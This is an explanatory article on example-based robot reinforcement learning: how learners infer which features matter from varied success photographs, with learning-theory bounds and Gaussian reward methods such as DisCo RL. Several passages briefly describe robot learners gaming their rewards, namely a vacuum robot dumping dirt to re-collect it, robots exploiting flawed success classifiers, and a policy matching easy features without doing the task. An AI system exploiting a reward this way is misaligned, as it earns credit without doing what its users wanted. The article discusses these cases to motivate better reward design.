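# Learning which features matter from varied examples of success

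## What does a set of goal examples say that one goal image does not?

Example-based control is a form of reinforcement learning in which a user specifies a robot's task by supplying examples of states where the task is already done, without writing a scoring formula or giving a demonstration. To get a mug onto a coaster, the user provides photographs of mugs standing on coasters, and the robot learns by trial and error how to produce such a scene. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) had a real robot arm push a mug until it stood completely within a coaster, from a starting position that changed between trials. The users supplied 80 photographs of success and labelled 25 more images that the robot selected during practice. After about 90 minutes of practice, the arm succeeded in all ten test trials.

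One photograph is enough to show a mug on a coaster. Having 80 helps partly because neural networks need data, but also because the photographs can differ from one another, and those differences contain information about the task that no single photograph does.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning divides the robot's work into time steps. At each step the world is in some *state* s; in the mug experiment the state was a colour camera image of 84 by 84 pixels. The robot takes an *action* a, here a movement of the tip of its arm, and the world passes into a new state. The *policy*, π(a | s), is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. The *reward* r is a number that measures how good a state is or, in the more general form that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses, how good it is to perform a given action there. The robot learns by changing its policy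 so as to raise the total reward it can expect over a trial,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The learning algorithm learns what the user wants only through the reward, so someone must supply a reward that matches the task. For the mug, a programmer would need software that finds both objects in the image and checks whether one is inside the other, and would need new software for the next task. Singh and colleagues list workarounds from earlier projects, such as thermal cameras to track liquids and accelerometers to detect whether a door is open. Hand-written rewards can also have loopholes. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) repeats the textbook example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded for picking up dirt, and so could keep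 dumping the dirt out and picking it up again.

### What one photograph leaves open

Suppose the user gives the robot a single goal image, in which a white mug stands on a cork coaster on an oak table, in morning light, with its handle to the right and the robot's arm at rest to one side. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (2025) defines a goal as a subset of all the states that the environment can take. The image shows one member of that subset but not which other states belong to it. A blue mug would probably do as well. The handle may be free to point anywhere, or the user may be right-handed and want it on the right. The image also doesn't show whether the table, the light or the pose of the arm matters.

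A robot that only compares what it sees with the goal image treats every detail of the image as part of the goal. The simplest comparison takes the difference between the two images pixel by pixel and rewards the robot for making it small. If the goal image shows a mug on an oak table in morning light, the oak and the light count towards success too, and they may count for more than the mug because the table fills more of the frame. Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, call this over-specification, because a goal image for pushing one object also fixes the position of every other object and of the robot itself. In their simulated tasks, a reward learned from language instructions did about 30% better than goal images. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, describe the same problem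 using probability. A single goal state corresponds to a distribution with all its mass on that state, whereas ignoring a feature means treating all its values as equally likely.

An image can also contain too little information. *Rearrangement* (2020) points out that an object outside the frame could be anywhere. A photograph of the mug from the side does not show whether there is still coffee in it.

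Goal images are still used despite these problems. *π0.7* (2026) describes a general-purpose robot model that receives pictures of the near future alongside its verbal instructions, because "open the fridge door" leaves out how the arm should grasp the handle. The extra detail is useful there. It also does little harm, because another model generates the picture from what the robot currently sees, so the light and furniture should mostly match already, unlike those in a photograph from another kitchen.

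### What the differences between photographs add

Now the user takes two more photographs and changes things between them.

| Feature | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the mug | white | blue | red | irrelevant |
| Table | oak | steel | oak | irrelevant |
| Light | morning sun | lamp | dusk | irrelevant |
| Direction of the handle | right | left | towards the camera | irrelevant |
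| Robot's arm | at rest | above the mug | out of view | irrelevant |
| Material of the coaster | cork | cork | cork | required |
| Mug within the coaster's edge | yes | yes | yes | required |

Each photograph is a *success example*, a state or image in which the task is already done, with no record of how anyone did it. Together the photographs form the *example set*. The last column follows the rule that the learner treats a feature as irrelevant if it changes from one success example to another, and as required if it stays the same in all of them. A *relevant feature* is a property that success actually depends on, and any other property is an *irrelevant feature*. If the learner correctly treats a feature as irrelevant, its judgement of success stays the same when that feature changes. This is called *invariance*.

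These features include relations between objects. The mug may be at the left end of the table in one picture and at the right end in another, but the coaster moves with it, so their positions relative to each other stay the same. Nasiriany and colleagues give the example of a robot packing a box, where the items' positions relative to the box define the task, not their absolute positions.

Examples of success can rule out a requirement more conclusively than they can establish one. A single success with a blue mug refutes the idea that the mug must be white, but no number of successes with the cork coaster listed in the table proves that the coaster must be cork, because the user may own only one. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) reports that the coaster in the real experiment was white. If it was white in all 80 photographs, the photographs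 couldn't settle whether a wooden one would have counted.

Success examples alone can never rule out the hypothesis that every state is a success, because it fits any set of them. To exclude it, the learner needs either a built-in preference for narrow descriptions or some states that are not successes. *Rearrangement* suggests providing such states as "non-goal" environments, which help an agent separate important attributes from unimportant ones.

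Some researchers have deliberately varied the features that don't affect success so that a model would learn to ignore them. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) trained a model to recognise arrangements of objects. They put the robot's arm in a random position in every training image because the arm does not determine success. For a task about the shape of a rope, they moved the rope all over the table, gave it one of five colours and changed its shape slightly, since only the rough shape mattered.

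In a simulated navigation experiment, every method received five pictures of success. Two methods treated the pictures as separate goal images. A reward based on pixel distance to the nearest picture led to success in 33% of trials, and one based on distance in a learned feature space led to success in 44%. A trained model that judged whether a new view belonged with the five reached 77.8%. The comparison somewhat favours the trained model, because it had already learned from labelled successes and failures on other tasks, but it does show that using examples together can work better than treating each as a separate goal.

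### From examples to a reward

The usual way to turn a set of examples into a reward is to train a *classifier*, a model that outputs the probability that a case belongs to a given class. It is trained on *positives*, states labelled as success, and *negatives*, states labelled as not success. If g(s) is the model's output for state s, the penalty is −log g(s) for each positive and −log(1 − g(s)) for each negative, and training adjusts the model until the total penalty is small. A classifier whose output is used as the reward is called a *success classifier*.

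Papers differ in how they turn the classifier's output into a reward. Singh and colleagues used log g(s), which is about −4.6 when the classifier gives a state a 1% chance of being a success and about −0.1 at 90%. They chose it partly because it often rises smoothly as the robot gets closer to the goal, which gives the robot some guidance before it has ever succeeded. *PAKT* (2026), which trains robots on assembly tasks such as inserting memory modules, gives a reward of 1 when the output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. *WoVR+* (2026) takes its labels from recorded attempts. Every frame from the first success onwards is a positive, while earlier frames and all frames of failed attempts are negatives. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) still count classifiers fitted to examples among the main sources of reward for robots.

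The classifier infers what matters from variation indirectly, by learning which features separate positives from negatives. If white and blue mugs turn up equally often in both groups, colour does not help separate them, and training tends to leave it unused. The mug's position relative to the coaster does help. Cork was constant in every photograph, but if the robot practises with the same cork coaster and its failures supply the negatives, cork appears in both groups, so requiring it does not help the classifier separate them. If the user took all the photographs by day and the robot practises at night, however, brightness separates the groups perfectly, and the classifier may come to rely on it. An irrelevant feature used in this way is a *spurious feature*.

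Negative examples matter as much as examples of success, but they are awkward to obtain. Xie and colleagues remark that users find showing failure counter-intuitive, whereas showing success comes naturally. Singh explains that a user who did try would have to cover everything the robot might reach, because the robot searches for high reward and will find any state that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, a problem called *classifier exploitation*. With a classifier that was trained once and never updated, the robot solved the mug task in none of the ten trials. Event-based inverse control, the method of Fu and colleagues, takes its negative examples from the robot's own recent states instead of from the user.

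A success classifier can also represent a goal with several separate solutions. Singh and colleagues trained the robot arm to put a book into a bookshelf with more than one empty slot, using examples that showed books in different slots. The arm usually chose the nearest empty one. With a single goal image, it would have headed for the same slot from every starting position.

### Examples and demonstrations

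A success example contains much less than a *demonstration*, which records a whole performance, usually state by state and action by action. Imitation learning fits a policy to the demonstrated actions, while reinforcement learning, as Gao and colleagues put it, optimises outcomes. Fu and colleagues distinguish showing *how* to solve a task from showing *what* the result should be.

Giving success examples is much less work for a person than giving demonstrations. Demonstrating a task to a robot arm often means guiding the arm by hand or steering it remotely, and Singh and colleagues describe both as unintuitive. To make a success example, the person puts the mug on the coaster and takes a picture. To make another, they turn the mug so the handle points a different way and take another picture.

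The person providing the examples doesn't have to be able to do the task the way the robot must. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) notes that someone with two arms can arrange an example scene for a robot with one, or search the internet for pictures of the finished job. *Recursive Classification* (Eysenbach, 2021) adds that the user may even be quite bad at the task, as long as they can look back and pick out the few states in which they solved it.

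Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* that a picture of a loaded dishwasher doesn't show the long series of actions that loaded it. A robot given only such pictures may practise for a very long time before it first succeeds. They gave a real robot arm 50 examples per task and added example sets for simpler skills such as reaching and grasping. The arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while a comparison method without the simpler skills learned neither. Goal examples cannot specify some tasks. Nair and colleagues mention closing a drawer slowly, where success depends on the path, and a photograph of a closed drawer looks the same however fast the drawer was closed.

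### Two assumptions

The learner can infer which features matter from variation among the examples only if the user's examples vary in every irrelevant feature and the learner generalises over that variation instead of memorising the examples.

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) studied both requirements with sentences instead of photographs. A sentence such as "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place, but its label depends on only one of them. With one example of each label and no informative instruction, people and models mostly had to guess. The researchers note that more examples identify the right feature if the features are sufficiently decorrelated. In the kitchen, this means the user should not always change the mug and the table together.

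A learner may use examples poorly even when they are sufficient to identify the task. Tamkin and colleagues compared the language models of the time with an ideal reasoner that answers perfectly as soon as the examples fit only one task. Given up to 20 examples, the best model beat the human participants, but every model did much worse than the ideal reasoner.

A robot could memorise its success examples because the formal problem allows it. Ablett and colleagues require only that the learned reward score each success example at least as high as any state the robot has visited. A lookup table that gives 1 to the stored photographs and 0 to everything else meets that condition, but is useless for a mug that isn't in those photographs. Eysenbach and colleagues devised a test that such a table would fail. A simulated robot had to reach for a red object whose size changed between attempts, so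 it could never reproduce any success example exactly. Their method, recursive classification, predicts future success without a separate reward function, and it solved the task from camera images. Reaching is mechanically easy, though, and their method and all the methods they compared it with performed poorly on image versions of harder manipulation tasks.

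## How much variation does it take to rule out an irrelevant feature?

Suppose an idealised learner generalises perfectly, so the only doubt is whether the user has taken enough photographs. The learner describes each photograph by a fixed list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the mug is white, the table is oak, the light is bright and the mug stands within the coaster's edge. The task is a *conjunction*, meaning a list of requirements that a state must meet all at once. The learner is given this fact in advance and has to work out which requirements are on the list.

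### Deleting requirements

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave a procedure that needs only success examples. The learner starts with every possible requirement, including contradictory ones, such as that the mug must be white and that it must not be white. No state can meet them all. The learner then deletes every requirement that an example violates.

The first photograph shows a white mug on a coaster, on an oak table, in bright light. The learner deletes the conditions it violates, which are "not white", "not oak", "not bright" and "not within the edge", and the remaining list describes that one photograph exactly. The second photograph shows a blue mug on a coaster, on a steel table, again in bright light, so the learner deletes "white" and "oak" and keeps "bright" and "within the edge". Bright light isn't necessary, but the learner will keep requiring it until it receives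 a dim photograph.

This learner can only err by being too strict. A success never violates a true requirement, so the learner never deletes one, and its list always contains the whole task plus perhaps some false requirements. It may reject a mug that stands properly on its coaster in a dark kitchen, but it will not accept a mug that stands beside the coaster. A robot trained this way wastes effort on false requirements it can meet, such as turning the handle to the right, and may get no reward at all if one is outside its control, such as daylight. The robot can't exploit the classifier, provided the task is a conjunction of the listed features.

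The procedure extends to features with more than two values. In Mitchell's (1997) scheme, a hypothesis gives each feature either a required value or a "don't care", and the learner changes a required value to "don't care" as soon as a success shows a different one. The lecture notes *Concept Learning* list this procedure as Find-S. It would drop the mug's colour, the table, the light, the handle and the arm after photographs 1 and 2 in the earlier table, and photograph 3 would lead to no further changes.

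How many examples are enough? Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the standard bound for a learner that always finds a hypothesis consistent with its examples:

$$n = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here |H| is the number of hypotheses, ε is the error rate the user will tolerate, and δ is the probability that an unlucky sample leads to a rule with an error rate above ε. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, because the task can require, forbid or ignore each feature. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 250 examples. The bound holds for any distribution of examples, including one that contains only successes. The error rate is then the share of successes that the learner rejects.

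That share refers only to photographs of the kind the user takes, which is a serious limitation. If 95% of the user's photographs show daylight, a rule that requires daylight rejects only 5% of them, which is within the 10% allowance, but it gives no reward to a robot that practises at night.

### How many false requirements survive

It is more informative to count the false requirements directly. Suppose there are d irrelevant yes-or-no features, and each takes its usual value with probability q in any photograph, independently of the other photographs. A false requirement about a feature survives n photographs only if the feature never changes. Either all n show the usual value, with probability qⁿ, or all n show the unusual one, with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Reischuk and Zeugmann (1998), in *Analyzing the Average-Case Behavior of Conjunctive Learning Algorithms*, derive this survival probability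 for a single feature. Adding it up over all d features gives the expected number of survivors:

$$d\left(q^n + (1-q)^n\right).$$

For d = 20 the results are as follows.

| Photographs | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 11.8 | 19.0 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 7.0 | 18.1 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 2.4 | 16.4 |
| 80 | practically 0 | 0.004 | 9.0 |

Five photographs in which each irrelevant feature is equally likely to take either of two values will, on average, rule out more of those features than 20 photographs in which each takes its usual value 90% of the time. If each feature changed in only one photograph in a hundred, even 80 photographs, as many as Singh and colleagues' users supplied for the real mug task, would still leave about nine false requirements.

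The same expression is an upper limit on the probability that any false requirement survives. To push that probability below 5%, the user needs 10 photographs at q = 0.5, 57 at q = 0.9 and 597 at q = 0.99. With 40 irrelevant features instead of 20, the first two figures rise only to 11 and 64. The number of photographs needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features, but roughly in inverse proportion to how often each feature departs from its usual value. A user would therefore do better to vary the scene, for example by moving the lamp and changing the tablecloth, than to take more photographs of the same arrangement.

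A user who arranges the scenes deliberately can beat all of these figures. Reischuk and Zeugmann show that two examples are enough in the best case, when the second differs from the first in every irrelevant feature. When features are set by coin toss, the learner needs at most eight examples on average for d = 20. In the worst case there is no limit, because the user may keep supplying the same uninformative picture.

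It is easy to repeat examples this way by accident. The formula applies to independent photographs, and 80 pictures taken on one afternoon provide only one draw of the weather. Taking them over four afternoons gives four draws. At q = 0.9, a false requirement about the weather then survives with probability 0.66, however many pictures the user takes each day.

If 20 photographs in a row are bright, the learner cannot tell whether the task requires bright light or the user rarely photographs in the dark. No formula for n removes this difficulty. Reischuk and Zeugmann can say when their learner may stop because they assume known limits on how common or rare each feature is.

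### When every photograph is bright

The elimination procedure is crude here because it requires bright light just as firmly after the first photograph as after the twentieth. A learner that reasons with probabilities can treat the requirement as tentative at first and become more confident in it as more brightly lit photographs appear.

Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, works this out on the assumption that the examples are a random sample of the states in which the task is done. If a hypothesis h counts |h| states as successes, each of them had a chance of 1/|h| of being the one shown, so the probability of n particular examples is

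$$p(X \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}$$

if all of them fall within h, and zero otherwise. Smaller hypotheses therefore gain on larger ones with every example that fits both, and the advantage grows exponentially. Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle*.

Suppose the light has four equally likely levels and three photographs are all bright. If the task requires bright light, all three were certain to be bright. If any light will do, the probability of that was (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. The evidence therefore favours "bright light required" over "any light" by 64 to 1. A learner that initially thought "any light" a thousand times more likely would still favour it after three photographs, by about 16 to 1. After five bright photographs, the evidence favours "bright light required" by 1,024 to 1, so the learner would slightly favour that requirement even though it is false.

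One dim photograph rules out a requirement for bright light, because it would have probability zero if the task required bright light. A fourth bright photograph raises the odds for this false requirement to 256 to 1, and more examples of the same kind make the learner even more confident in it.

How strongly a run of bright photographs suggests that brightness is required depends on how the learner thinks the photographs came about. If it knows that nine in ten of the user's pictures are bright whatever the task, three bright ones favour a brightness requirement by only 1.4 to 1, and 20 favour it by about 8 to 1. These odds are 1/qⁿ, the inverse of the main term in the survival formula. A learner that wrongly assumes four equally likely brightness levels would put the odds after 20 bright photographs at more than a trillion to one.

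Tenenbaum contrasts random sampling from the task with a process that ignores the task, as when the learner picks objects and a teacher labels them. In the second case, a success rules out the hypotheses it contradicts but doesn't favor any of the remaining ones over another, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many bright pictures the learner sees. The images that Singh and colleagues' robot picked for its user to label are closer to this case, because the robot's search determined what they showed. Photographs that a user takes to illustrate the task are closer to random sampling, though people rarely sample the states of a kitchen at random.

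People also seem to make the distinction, though unreliably. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when he made it explicit that the examples came from the category in question, but still not consistently.

### Why the learner needs a restriction

Everything so far depends on the assumption that the task is a conjunction. Without some such assumption, a lookup table of the stored photographs fits them as well as "every state succeeds" does. Riddle (1999) makes the general point that a learner with no prior assumptions about the target has no rational basis for classifying any case it hasn't seen.

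Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million possible states. Without restrictions on the task, any set of those states could be the set of successes. For any state not among the examples, the sets that fit the examples come in pairs that differ only in whether they include that state, so exactly half of them include it. A thousand more examples of other states would not change that fraction.

The size principle doesn't help a learner that can consider any set of states as a hypothesis, because it favours memorising the examples. Suppose the true task requires two of the 20 features and leaves the rest free, so that 2¹⁸ states are successes. After five different examples, the size principle favours the hypothesis that only those five states succeed over the true one by about 4 × 10²³ to 1. To avoid memorising, the learner needs either a rule that excludes such hypotheses from the start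 or a very low initial probability for them.

Learning theorists have worked out which restrictions are strong enough. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of hypotheses that fit the examples the *version space*, and the set of states that all those hypotheses classify as done the *closure*. A cautious learner accepts only the states in the closure. If hypotheses must be conjunctions, the closure is exactly what the elimination procedure produces, while with no restriction it contains only the examples.

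Whether this caution works depends on how the hypotheses overlap. The *VC dimension* of a class of hypotheses is the largest number of states that the hypotheses can divide into successes and failures in every possible way. By the classical criterion, which Ben-David and colleagues restate, a class is learnable from successes alone exactly when its VC dimension stays finite after adding all the intersections of its members. The criterion allows the learner to answer with a rule from outside the class. Conjunctions meet this criterion because combining two lists of requirements makes another list of requirements, so the intersections are already in the class.

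A learner that sees only successes and must never accept a failure can't learn even some classes that look much simpler. In *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) consider an infinite set of states and a class that contains "every state succeeds" and, for each state, "every state but this one succeeds". With labelled successes and failures, this class is about as easy to learn as a class can be, since its VC dimension is 1. The learner that sees only successes can't learn it, because no number of successes shows whether there is an exception somewhere. It still can't if it is allowed to ask about states it chooses.

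Linear rules are a more practical case. A linear rule classifies a state as a success if a weighted sum of its features passes a threshold, and a classifier's last step often has this form. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) notes that even these rules are not learnable from positive examples alone when nothing is known about the distribution of the examples. They become learnable when negative examples are added. Hanneke and colleagues found that linear rules are also learnable from successes if the learner can choose states and ask the user whether they count as successes. Asking a person to label selected camera images is a rough version of this.

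*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) reports that the standard axioms of set theory sometimes can neither prove nor disprove that a class of rules is learnable, when the learner makes no random choices and must answer with a rule from that class. This problem doesn't arise for conjunctions, because the elimination procedure is deterministic and always answers with a conjunction.

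### Features that vary and still matter

The rule "it varies, so it is irrelevant" is valid when a task's only requirement is that certain listed features have particular values. It is not valid for every task, and placing a mug on a coaster is a counterexample.

Suppose the coaster is 2 cm wider than the base of the mug, so the mug can stand up to 1 cm left or right of centre. Its offset will vary between photographs. A learner that concludes from this that the offset is irrelevant will accept a mug hanging over the edge. The offset is a *ranged* feature, meaning that it matters only when it goes outside certain limits.

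Tenenbaum's model applies directly to ranges. Suppose the examples span a width w, and the learner has no prior view about how wide the permitted range is. The probability that a value at distance x beyond the examples is also acceptable is then

$$\left(\frac{w}{w+x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If three photographs cover the central centimetre, from 0.5 cm left to 0.5 cm right, a mug 1 cm to the right of centre has a 0.44 probability of counting as a success. With ten photographs in the same centimetre, the probability drops to 0.03, although the mug is still just within the edge. If the ten photographs instead cover 1.8 cm, from 0.9 cm left to 0.9 cm right, the probability is 0.61. Adding photographs without widening their range again strengthens the false requirement that the mug be near the centre, which a wider range would weaken. A feature is fully irrelevant only when its permitted range includes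 every value it can have.

Tenenbaum tested the model by showing six people 216 sets of dots each. The dots stood for healthy levels of insulin and cholesterol, and people drew a rectangle to mark the full range of healthy levels. They left a wider margin around the dots when the dots were more spread out, and a narrower one when there were more dots. A rule that always takes the smallest rectangle around the dots would leave no margin, and a learner without the size principle would leave the same margin every time. The Bayesian model, whose only adjustable number was the expected size of a rectangle, closely fitted people's average responses. The sample was small, but the results clearly distinguished the models.

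A feature may also be restricted to a few separate values. The handle might point left or right but never towards the wall, just as the book in Singh and colleagues' bookshelf could go into any of several open slots. A learner that treats the handle's direction as irrelevant as soon as it has seen two values loses this restriction. Valiant's procedure can keep it if the starting list also contains requirements of the form "A or B", such as "handle left or handle right". The learner deletes such a requirement only when an example satisfies neither half.

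Alternatives of this kind can also express relations. The mug and the coaster change ends of the table together, so both positions vary, and a learner that considers only single features drops both. It will then accept a mug at one end of the table with the coaster at the other, which is a failure. The guarantee that a learner never accepts a failure holds only if its hypotheses can express the task. Two requirements are enough to express this one: "mug at the left or coaster not at the left", and "coaster at the left or mug not at the left". Every photograph satisfies both, so a learner that considers alternatives keeps both. Position here is a *relational* feature, because the objects can be at either end of the table but must be at the same end.

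Servedio describes the general technique as treating every combination of this kind as a new feature and running the same deletion procedure on the longer list. This adds many more false requirements to eliminate. Twenty irrelevant features yield 760 requirements that join two different features with "or". If the features vary independently and evenly, a photograph violates any one of these with probability 1/4, compared with 1/2 for a requirement about a single feature. About 180 of the 760 remain after five photographs, and about 2.4 after 20. If each feature instead takes its usual value nine times in ten, about 213 remain after 20 photographs.

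Someone can avoid that difficulty by supplying the relation as a feature. The idealised learner began with "within the coaster's edge" as one of its features, so a simple conjunction was enough. A camera image contains only pixels, so someone or something has to construct that feature. Valiant anticipated a version of this when he argued that, if machines can learn only simple concepts directly, a good teacher would have to identify and name the intermediate concepts and present them in order.

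The longer list also changes how the photographs should be taken. If the learner considers only single features, changing everything at once is most efficient, and two photographs can be enough. But a learner that considers pairs can't use a white mug on an oak table and a blue mug on a steel table to rule out "the mug is white exactly when the table is oak", which has the same form as the true relation between mug and coaster. A photograph of a blue mug on the oak table rules it out. No successful example can rule out the relation between mug and coaster, because a mug at the other end of the table from its coaster is not a success.

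## Can irrelevance be read directly from the spread of the examples?

Positions and angles are continuous, so a learner can measure how much they vary between examples, not just whether they vary. The usual measure is the *standard deviation*, roughly the typical distance of a value from the average. Suppose that across the photographs, the mug's offset from the coaster has a standard deviation of a few millimetres, while its distance from the window has a standard deviation of half a metre. Then the offset probably matters and the distance from the window probably doesn't.

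This use of spread comes from programming by demonstration, in which a person teaches a robot by showing it how to do a task. *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot* (Calinon, Guenter and Billard, 2007) used spread to decide which parts of a demonstration to reproduce, a problem known in the field as "what to imitate". A teacher moved the arms of a small humanoid robot through each task four to seven times. The robot recorded its joint angles, its hand positions, and its hand positions relative to the object. A statistical model then estimated the average and spread of each measurement at every moment of the task. When the object was in a new place, the robot could not match all the averages at once, so it gave the most weight to the measurements that had varied least.

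In one task, the robot picked up a bucket and carried it to a fixed spot. Over seven demonstrations, the position of the hands relative to the bucket varied little during the grasp, and their position in the room varied little at the end. When the bucket started somewhere new, the robot adapted its approach and otherwise broadly followed the demonstrated path.

The method depends on how much the teacher varies the examples. Calinon and colleagues remark that an expert explores as much of the permitted variation as possible, while a naive user may repeat the task the same way every time. In that case, every feature varies little, and the robot treats the user's habits as requirements.

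### A reward from a bell curve

Nasiriany and colleagues apply the same idea to success examples instead of demonstrations. Their method, *distribution-conditioned reinforcement learning* (DisCo RL), fits a probability distribution to the example set and rewards the robot for reaching states likely under it. The reward is the logarithm of the distribution's density at the current state.

The simplest distribution they use is a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many features. It has a mean μ, which lists the average value of every feature, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. The learner picks the μ and Σ that make the examples most probable, which for a Gaussian are just the average and covariance of the examples themselves. Without a constant that makes no difference to the robot's choices, the reward is

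$$r(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu).$$

This is minus half the square of what *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (2020) calls the Mahalanobis distance, a distance measured in units of the examples' spread. If the features vary independently, each contributes a penalty of (error)² / (2 × standard deviation²).

Suppose the task is to put a red block in a certain place, and there is also a blue block on the table. In the examples, position along the table has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm for the red block and 10 cm for the blue block. If the red block is 5 cm from its average position, the penalty is 25 / (2 × 0.25) = 50. For the blue block, the same error gives a penalty of 25 / (2 × 100) = 0.125. This is 400 times smaller because the blue block's standard deviation is 20 times larger and the penalty is divided by the square of the standard deviation. A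 reward based on plain distance to a goal state would penalise both errors equally.

The blue block's position still affects the score. If the block is a metre from its average position, the penalty is 50, as much as for the red block's 5 cm error. An irrelevant feature would need a flat curve, but a bell curve always falls away from its centre. A bell curve is also slightly wrong for a ranged feature such as the mug's offset, because a mug 1 cm off centre is as much a success as a centred one but scores lower.

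In practice, DisCo RL removes most of these small penalties. The researchers rescaled the inverse covariance matrix so that its largest entry was 1, then set every entry with an absolute value below 0.25 to zero (Pong, 2021, *Goal-Directed Exploration and Skill Reuse*). The blue block's weight falls far below that threshold, so the robot can leave the block anywhere. This procedure can also remove looser requirements. If a task needs the mug placed to within about half a centimetre and a spoon to within about 5 cm, while everything else varies by 20 cm, the spoon's weight is set to zero.

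### Features that vary together

The mug and the coaster can be anywhere on the table as long as they are together, and a Gaussian can express this through the off-diagonal entries of Σ. Suppose that in the examples the coaster's position along the table has a standard deviation of 20 cm, and the mug's offset from the coaster has one of 0.5 cm. If c and m are the positions of the coaster and the mug relative to the average, the reward becomes

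$$r = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c^2}{20^2} + \frac{(m-c)^2}{0.5^2}\right).$$

Moving both objects 10 cm from the average gives a penalty of 0.125, while moving only the mug 10 cm gives a penalty of 200. A *diagonal* Gaussian, which ignores how features vary together, would give a penalty of only about 0.125 for moving the mug off its coaster, because the mug's position varied widely in the examples.

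The relation must be roughly linear, though. If the mug can stand anywhere on a circle of radius 20 cm around a hot kettle, its average offset from the kettle is zero, so the Gaussian gives the highest reward for putting the mug exactly where the kettle is.

Some relations involve something outside the current state, such as a layout that the user requests afresh each time. For these, Nasiriany and colleagues collect pairs of states. One member of the pair, s, shows a state in which one step is done, for instance with the first object in place, and the other, s_f, shows the finished layout. They fit one Gaussian to the pairs and then, given a new layout, compute the distribution of states in which that step is done. For a single feature, its mean is

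$$\bar\mu = \mu_s + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(s, s_f)}{\mathrm{var}(s_f)}\,(s_f - \mu_f).$$

If the mug always stands in the same place in both members of a pair, the fraction is about 1, so the target moves a centimetre when the requested position moves a centimetre. For an object that this step doesn't involve, the fraction is near zero and the spread stays wide. This handles goals that change from one trial to the next, but it doesn't help with the kettle, because the mean can only shift in proportion to the requested layout and the permitted spread is the same for every layout.

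### One policy for many tasks

A robot trained on a fixed reward has to be retrained when the user provides a new set of examples. DisCo RL instead gives the distribution to the policy as an input, and the policy chooses actions according to π(a | s, μ, Σ). In principle this covers every task whose reward r(s) depends only on the state, because the logarithm of a density proportional to e^{r(s)} is r(s) plus a constant. In practice, the kind of distribution the designer chooses limits which tasks the policy can be given. A Gaussian can express relatively few tasks but is easy to fit and to pass to a policy.

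The robot also reuses its practice across tasks. Suppose it tried to put the mug on the left but knocked it to the right. The algorithm can relabel part of that attempt as practice for a different goal by replacing the mean with a state the robot reached, and the covariance with one from another task. The researchers found that relabelling, especially of the mean, sped up learning.

### What the experiments found

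Nasiriany and colleagues tested DisCo RL in simulation, with 30 to 50 examples per task. In the task closest to the mug and coaster, a robot arm had to put a red block in a tray. The positions of the tray, the arm and three other blocks varied randomly across the 30 examples, while the red block was always in the same position in the tray. In a second task, an object could go to any of four locations, and a third task used camera images. DisCo RL often performed nearly as well as a robot trained on the true reward, and consistently better than event-based inverse control, which often failed to learn at all.

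The researchers suggest that event-based inverse control failed because Fu and colleagues had developed it with hundreds or thousands of examples. Pong reports that his version did learn to reach a single state, so a simple programming error is unlikely. The comparison also favours a Gaussian because the state in the block task was a list of object positions, which means someone had already turned the scene into features. A Gaussian is well suited to representing a linear relation between two of those positions, whereas a neural network classifier has to learn that relation from among many other possible rules.

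In another experiment, the robot had to move four blocks, or assemble three shelves on a pole, with a different final layout each time. DisCo RL completed more of the steps than either event-based inverse control or a policy trained to reach single goal states. It had the advantage of examples for each step, which the single-goal policy did not use. During evaluation, Pong gave the single-goal policy a goal identical to the starting state except that the block was in its target position. The policy learned to match the position of the robot's hand, which was easy, and neglected the blocks. When every feature counts equally, a robot can earn reward by matching the easy ones without doing the task.

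### When the bell curve doesn't fit

With few examples, the spread of a single feature is easier to estimate than the relations between features. If the user places the blue block independently each time, with a true standard deviation of 10 cm, the block is very unlikely to seem fixed after three examples. The probability that the standard deviation measured from those examples falls below 1 cm is about 1%.

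Relations are harder to estimate because there are so many. If each position in the tray task takes two numbers, the state has 13 numbers, which form 78 pairs, and Σ has 91 separate entries to estimate. Even if no pair were related, about four would show a correlation stronger than 0.36 in 30 examples by chance. The learner could then wrongly conclude that the green block must move with the hand. The 0.25 threshold is partly a defence against this, and Pong found it helpful when examples were few.

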